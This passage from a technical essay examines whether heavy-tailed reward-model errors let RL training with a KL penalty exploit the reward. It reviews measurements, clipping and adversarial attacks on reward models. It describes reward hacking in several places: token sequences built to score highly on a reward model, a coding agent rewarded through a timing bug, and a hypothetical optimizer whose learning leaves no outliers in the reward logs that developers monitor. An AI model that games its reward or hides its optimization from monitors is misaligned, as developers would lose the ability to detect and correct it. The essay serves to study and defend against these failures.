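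The crossover was very easy to reach in this experiment. If the original scores were standard normal, the crossover at κ = 8 and β = 1 would be at a transformed reward of about 2, which 14% of base outputs would exceed. At κ = 1 there would be no crossover for any cap. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can fail when the base policy often produces outputs beyond the crossover, but not that training finds outputs with a probability of one in a billion. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores generally rose and leveled off, but part of that improvement may come from a stronger penalty, because β stayed at 1 and Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL divergence.

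### Would developers notice the outliers?

Even if training does reach such outputs, developers may notice them. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* argued that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being rare should be trivial to catch as outliers.

A lognormal error at the crossover of 150 is about 70 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who logs the largest reward in each batch could hardly miss it. The check should compare new rewards with those of the base policy, because comparing them only with recent batches could hide a gradual climb. For example, in the idealized search above, the best output scores about 22 in the first round and about 116 in the second, only about five times as much.

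The commenter saw one way around the objection. A model might come to pursue whatever its reward signal is, work out the reward function, and then produce a high-reward output that it never tried in training. The commenter considered this much more specific and speculative.

One of the post's authors called the criticism fair and said the main worry was future forms of reinforcement learning. A better optimizer might pursue high reward even in situations it never directly encountered in training. Its learning might also be opaque to people. For example, if an agent simulated situations internally without ever acting them out, the reward log would contain no outliers. The author had no particular sense that the field was moving in this direction.

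This reply matters most for the extreme constructions, because sample maxima no longer limit an optimizer that can generalize to outputs it has never sampled. For the crossovers that ordinary training can reach, monitoring is a good defense, as long as someone investigates the outliers and can tell whether their scores are accurate.

### Clipping the reward

Developers can also set the cap themselves. According to the same post, they can prevent the failure by bounding the reward or by limiting how much the policy may raise the probability of any action. Quantilizers, a method Jessica Taylor developed in 2016, work similarly to the second approach.

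A bounded reward also limits the probability ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and m, the normalizer is at least 1, so the best policy multiplies no output's probability by more than exp(m/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the largest factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. Errors that occur once in 2 million base outputs can then make up at most about 1% of the new policy's outputs. At β = 0.01, the largest factor is exp(100), which is too large to offer any practical protection.

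Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of bounding rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and had another model compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking, and so did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1, as expected if the ratio matters. The next table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, after one epoch of training.

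| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the reward minus a reference reward | 70.8% |

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues say it works well because learning is fast at the start, where the curve is steepest, and because the curve flattens gradually at high rewards.

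Clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of the mean also bounds it, but this failed completely, probably because the mean was a running average and the upper limit rose with the policy's rewards. These results are not direct evidence about heavy tails, because Fu and colleagues did not establish that their reward errors were heavy-tailed, and reward hacking also occurs with light-tailed errors.

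Clipping has a drawback when true utility is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. We can compare three strategies when profits are clipped to between −10 and 10.

| Strategy | True average | Average after clipping |
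|---|---|---|
| Always earns 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earns 1,000 once in 100 trades, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Loses 1,000 once in 100 trades, otherwise earns 2 | −8.0 | 1.9 |

Clipping reverses the order of the strategies, so the agent now prefers the one that loses the most money and ranks the most profitable one last. Clipping has therefore created a new reward error.

A smooth transformation keeps more information than clipping. For example, the logarithm of a lognormal reward is normal, so it has an MGF, and taking logarithms still ranks a gain of 1,000 above a gain of 10. But it also changes what the agent maximizes, because an average of logarithms gives large gains much less weight.

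Capping the reward does less harm when the raw reward was never the real goal. Kwa and colleagues cite Atari games, where researchers commonly clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1.

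## Do reward models have errors of this kind?

Researchers have not found heavy-tailed errors in trained reward models on ordinary outputs. In the experiments with heavy tails, either the experimenters added them or an attack on the reward model appeared to produce them. However, the largest samples contain only tens of thousands of outputs, and strong optimization favors outputs much rarer than one in tens of thousands.

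### The first measurements

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models that had done reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark: an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens drawn uniformly at random. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated, each starting from five random tokens.

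| Reward model | Inputs | Against a normal | Against an exponential | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | random tokens | close | not shown | not shown |
| Starling 7B-alpha | random tokens | heavier tail | unclear, with one outlier | about 0.20 in part, unstable elsewhere |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Llama's text | close, skewed left | lighter tail | never settles |

(Their text names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer of the random sequences, but they label the plots Starling.)

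They concluded that the rewards are probably light-tailed. They gave more weight to Llama's text than to the random tokens, which is sensible because the theorems concern outputs of the base policy, and nobody would use a base policy that generates random tokens.

These plots show the total reward U, while the theorems concern the error X. A light-tailed U still implies a light-tailed X if true utility V has a light lower tail, because we saw earlier that a heavy-tailed X would then make U heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed U would have been harder to interpret, because the tail could have come from V.

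The Hill plots add little, since lognormal and Weibull errors also produce Hill plots that never settle. The exponential plot is better evidence. Its slope would more than double between the top 10% and the top 0.1% of the sample if the error were lognormal with σ = 1 or Weibull with k = 1/2. For Starling on Llama's text, the curve bends the other way, which makes both of these errors implausible over the observed range. The same check would not rule out a lognormal error with σ = 0.1.

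Training can also favor rewards well above the observed range. The largest of 16,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4 standard deviations above the mean. At Ziegler and colleagues' β of 0.1 standard deviations, the optimal policy for a normally distributed reward has an average reward 10 standard deviations above the base policy's mean, a level the base policy exceeds with a probability of about 10⁻²³. The plots therefore don't cover the rewards that matter most at this β, and calling the optimum safe requires assuming that the normal shape continues from 4 standard deviations to 10 and beyond.

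### Searching for high rewards

Because random samples rarely contain extreme rewards, Kwa and colleagues also searched for them directly. They ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly changes tokens to raise the reward, on Starling for 1,000 iterations. The best input they reported had a reward of 2.24 and a log probability of −1,339.70 under Llama 2-chat.

Suppose a policy produces this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is about

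0.01 × (1,339.70 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats.

Kwa and colleagues report a gain in average reward of 0.0257, but the formula they print, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. The formula is probably missing a minus sign, as their KL formula is, and their result is correct if Llama's average reward is −0.3329. The gain is tiny either way. With the same 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a policy that kept only the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million outputs would raise the average of a normally distributed reward by about 4.9 standard deviations.

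The input adds about 0.002 to the reward per nat of KL divergence, so using it would beat the base policy only at a β below about 0.002, in Starling's units. If the input has the full 133 tokens, each token contributes about 10.1 nats on average. That corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 24,000, only slightly higher than the 1 in 32,000 from picking tokens at random from Llama's vocabulary.

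The KL divergence needed to produce one particular output is only an upper limit on the divergence needed to reach its reward. A policy can spread its probability over every output that scores as highly, and the divergence then depends on their total probability under the base model. If only ten of the 133 tokens were responsible for the high reward, and Llama could fill in the rest as usual, the divergence would fall from 1,340 nats to about 100. Kwa and colleagues did not test which tokens mattered. They also note that they searched only part of the space, so they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

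### Later measurements

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model scored a small Llama model's work on questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In nine cases chosen to check two earlier ones, the full score distribution was skewed or had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well. This agrees with the Starling result and has the same weakness, because the top 20% of a normal distribution begins only 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so most of the fitted points are not extreme.

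Tail estimates can also go wrong in the other direction, as Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found with toxicity scores. Zhou fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the highest scores and got three false signals:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.
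- The toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1, so their tail can't be heavy, yet the estimates of ξ for four language models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds and raised the threshold to the top 1%, they ranged from −0.18 to 0.
- Two models appeared to have different tails at one of five thresholds. The estimate for one of them changed too much at neighboring thresholds to support the difference.

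Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a generalized Pareto distribution nor checked whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. They had enough data to try, since the top 1% of 16,000 rewards is 160 observations. With that many observations, the standard error of ξ is about 0.08 when ξ is near zero. At that threshold, the values of ξ given earlier for a normal error and a Weibull error with k = 1/2 differ by roughly four standard errors.

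The second false signal does not apply to Starling, because its scores are not mapped to a fixed interval. It does matter for *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which estimates a tail index for each prompt from rewards r between 0 and 1. The method converts each reward to 1/(1 − r), so 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000, and then applies the Hill estimator. A "heavy tail" here describes how the rewards cluster near their maximum. The rewards themselves are bounded, so they have an MGF at every λ.

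### Rewards of incorrect answers

Researchers can come closer to measuring the error itself on problems with checkable answers. If true utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, any difference in reward between two incorrect answers is error.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems. The data contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but the rewards of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. The main exception was one of the four Skywork models.

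They also fitted the limiting distributions of extreme-value theory for one set of combinations, Pythia 12B on the MATH problems, and judged the fit reasonable. We cannot infer from this whether the errors have an MGF, because those distributions range from bounded ones to power laws.

The difference in variance can do harm even if every reward is normal. In Yano and colleagues' normal model, correct answers have mean reward μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect answers have μ_w and σ_w. The best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. If σ_w is larger than σ_c, the best incorrect answer therefore eventually overtakes the best correct one, at about

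n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

This is about 260 answers when the means are one unit apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3. Yano and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-n sampling sometimes rises and then falls, and that this happens particularly often with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

A KL penalty has the same difficulty. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct. Tilting a normal reward by λ multiplies the weight of its group by exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), so the odds of an incorrect answer become

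exp( −λ(μ_c − μ_w) + λ²(σ_w² − σ_c²)/2 ).

With the same numbers, the share of correct answers rises to 66% at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the odds of an incorrect answer are exp(24.5), so the optimal policy is almost never correct. Here the MGF is finite at every λ and an optimum always exists, so a large enough β solves the problem.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in true utility that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed to dependence between error and utility. They also mention the possibilities that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while open ones do not. In Yano and colleagues' data, the spread of the error depends on whether the answer is correct. This supports the dependence explanation, which does not require heavy-tailed errors.

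### Heavy tails by design

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues as an example of heavy-tailed reward scores, but Kwa and colleagues measured light-tailed ones. Zhang and colleagues later state that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so for their own experiments they made the rewards heavy-tailed themselves.

Their main experiment, described earlier, stretched the scores with a power κ. If the original scores are normal, the new ones have a tail like a Weibull error's with k = 2/κ, which is 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 for κ = 6, 8 and 10. The original scores came from a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model was used as the measure of true utility. Because the transformation preserves the order of the outputs, best-of-n sampling would pick the same output at every κ. The collapse under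 the KL penalty therefore came from the size of the rewards, not from a change in their ranking.

Zhang and colleagues compared sample MGFs to confirm that the transformation worked. For κ = 8 under KL training, they report 5.77 million for the transformed rewards and 1.80 for the original ones. But they computed both at λ = −0.4, and a negative λ gives more weight to low rewards, so the comparison describes the lower tail. They also report the slope of the logarithm of the sample MGF, which equals the average reward after tilting. For the transformed rewards it is −47.5, which is what the transformation produces from an original score of −1.62. The large MGF therefore comes from enlarging fairly ordinary low scores.

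In a second experiment, they added Weibull noise with k between 0.2 and 0.5 to the reward and subtracted the noise's mean. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the scores of the stronger reward model rose and then leveled off. They report no run with a KL penalty, so the experiment cannot show that Rényi did better than KL. If training draws new noise for each score, the noise is the harmless kind described earlier, which a policy cannot select for and which only makes learning less steady.

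### Heavy tails under attack

Zhang and colleagues built the heavy tail into every experiment except their third. In that experiment, they trained a small language model to attack a reward model by finding token sequences that score highly even when they make no sense as text. They used 5,000 prompts and β = 1, with either a KL penalty or a Rényi penalty of order 2 or 4. As a check, they scored the outputs with a separate reward model that had no influence on training.

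With the KL penalty, the attacked model's reward kept rising, while the separate model's score first rose and then fell. With the Rényi penalties, both scores tended to rise together, and the separate model's score leveled off. Under KL, the sample MGF of the attacked reward grew faster than that of a standard normal. The Rényi penalties reduced this difference, and order 4 reduced it more than order 2. Zhang and colleagues present these results as plots and give no effect sizes.

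They interpret the growth of the MGF as a sign of a heavy tail that the attack created. The evidence for this is weak, because a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1 also has an MGF that grows faster than the standard normal's. More importantly, the rewards came from policies trained to attack, which may have learned a successful trick for some prompts and not for others. That would stretch the upper tail whatever the base policy's rewards look like. As in the first experiment, the Rényi penalties may also have done better partly because they are stronger at the same β.

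The attacked model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the same model whose top 20% of scores looked normal on competition mathematics. The two findings are compatible because a reward model can give normal-looking scores to ordinary outputs and very high scores to strange ones that the base policy almost never produces. Whether this defeats a KL penalty depends on how rare the strange outputs are. One would have to estimate the base policy's total probability of producing outputs above each reward level, and check whether the KL divergence needed to reach that level grows more slowly than the reward. Kwa and colleagues made a start on this by reporting the log probability of the inputs they found.

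### Where could heavy tails come from?

Multiplication is the most familiar source of such errors. The logarithm of a product of many independent positive factors is the sum of their logarithms. This sum is roughly normal by the central limit theorem, so the product is roughly lognormal.

A product of many bounded factors can be close enough to lognormal to cause the same problem, even though the product is bounded. With 100 factors, each equally likely to be exp(0.1) or exp(−0.1), the logarithm of the product has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the product cannot exceed exp(10), or about 22,000. Its chance of reaching exp(5), about 148, is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ for a standard lognormal. We found earlier that a lognormal error begins to dominate the policy at about this level when β is 10. For the product, values of exp(6) and above contribute more than 100 million to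 the normalizer, so the best policy at β = 10 would produce extreme errors almost exclusively.

It is less clear why a reward model's error should be a product. Depth does not supply the factors if the trained network consists of linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. With its weights fixed, such a network's output grows at most in proportion to its input, so light-tailed inputs give light-tailed outputs at any depth. Vladimirova and colleagues found heavier tails in deeper layers, but they were studying a Bayesian network's prior, in which the weights are random.

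Transformers also multiply internal values by each other, so this argument does not cover them. But most transformers rescale their last internal state to a roughly fixed length before a final linear layer computes the reward, which caps the reward. For a state with 4,096 components, as in Llama 7B, the cap would be 64 standard deviations if the state pointed in a random direction. Real states do not, so this is only a rough guide. A cap that high would give little protection at β = 0.1 if the errors below it were lognormal.

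The usual training method doesn't limit extreme scores much either. Reward models commonly learn from pairs of outputs with the loss log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the preferred output minus that of the other. The loss is 0.00005 at d = 10 and 0.000000002 at d = 20, so doubling an already large lead barely changes it. Training therefore does little to produce enormous scores or to correct them.

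Kwa and colleagues are more concerned about future sources of reward, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. A reward need not come from a reward model. If an agent's reward is the projected growth of a business compounded over 100 weeks, the errors in the weekly estimates multiply, as in the example above. Ratios can be worse. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the factor by which it speeds up a program, and a timing bug records one microsecond for a run that takes a second. The measured speedup is then a million times too large.
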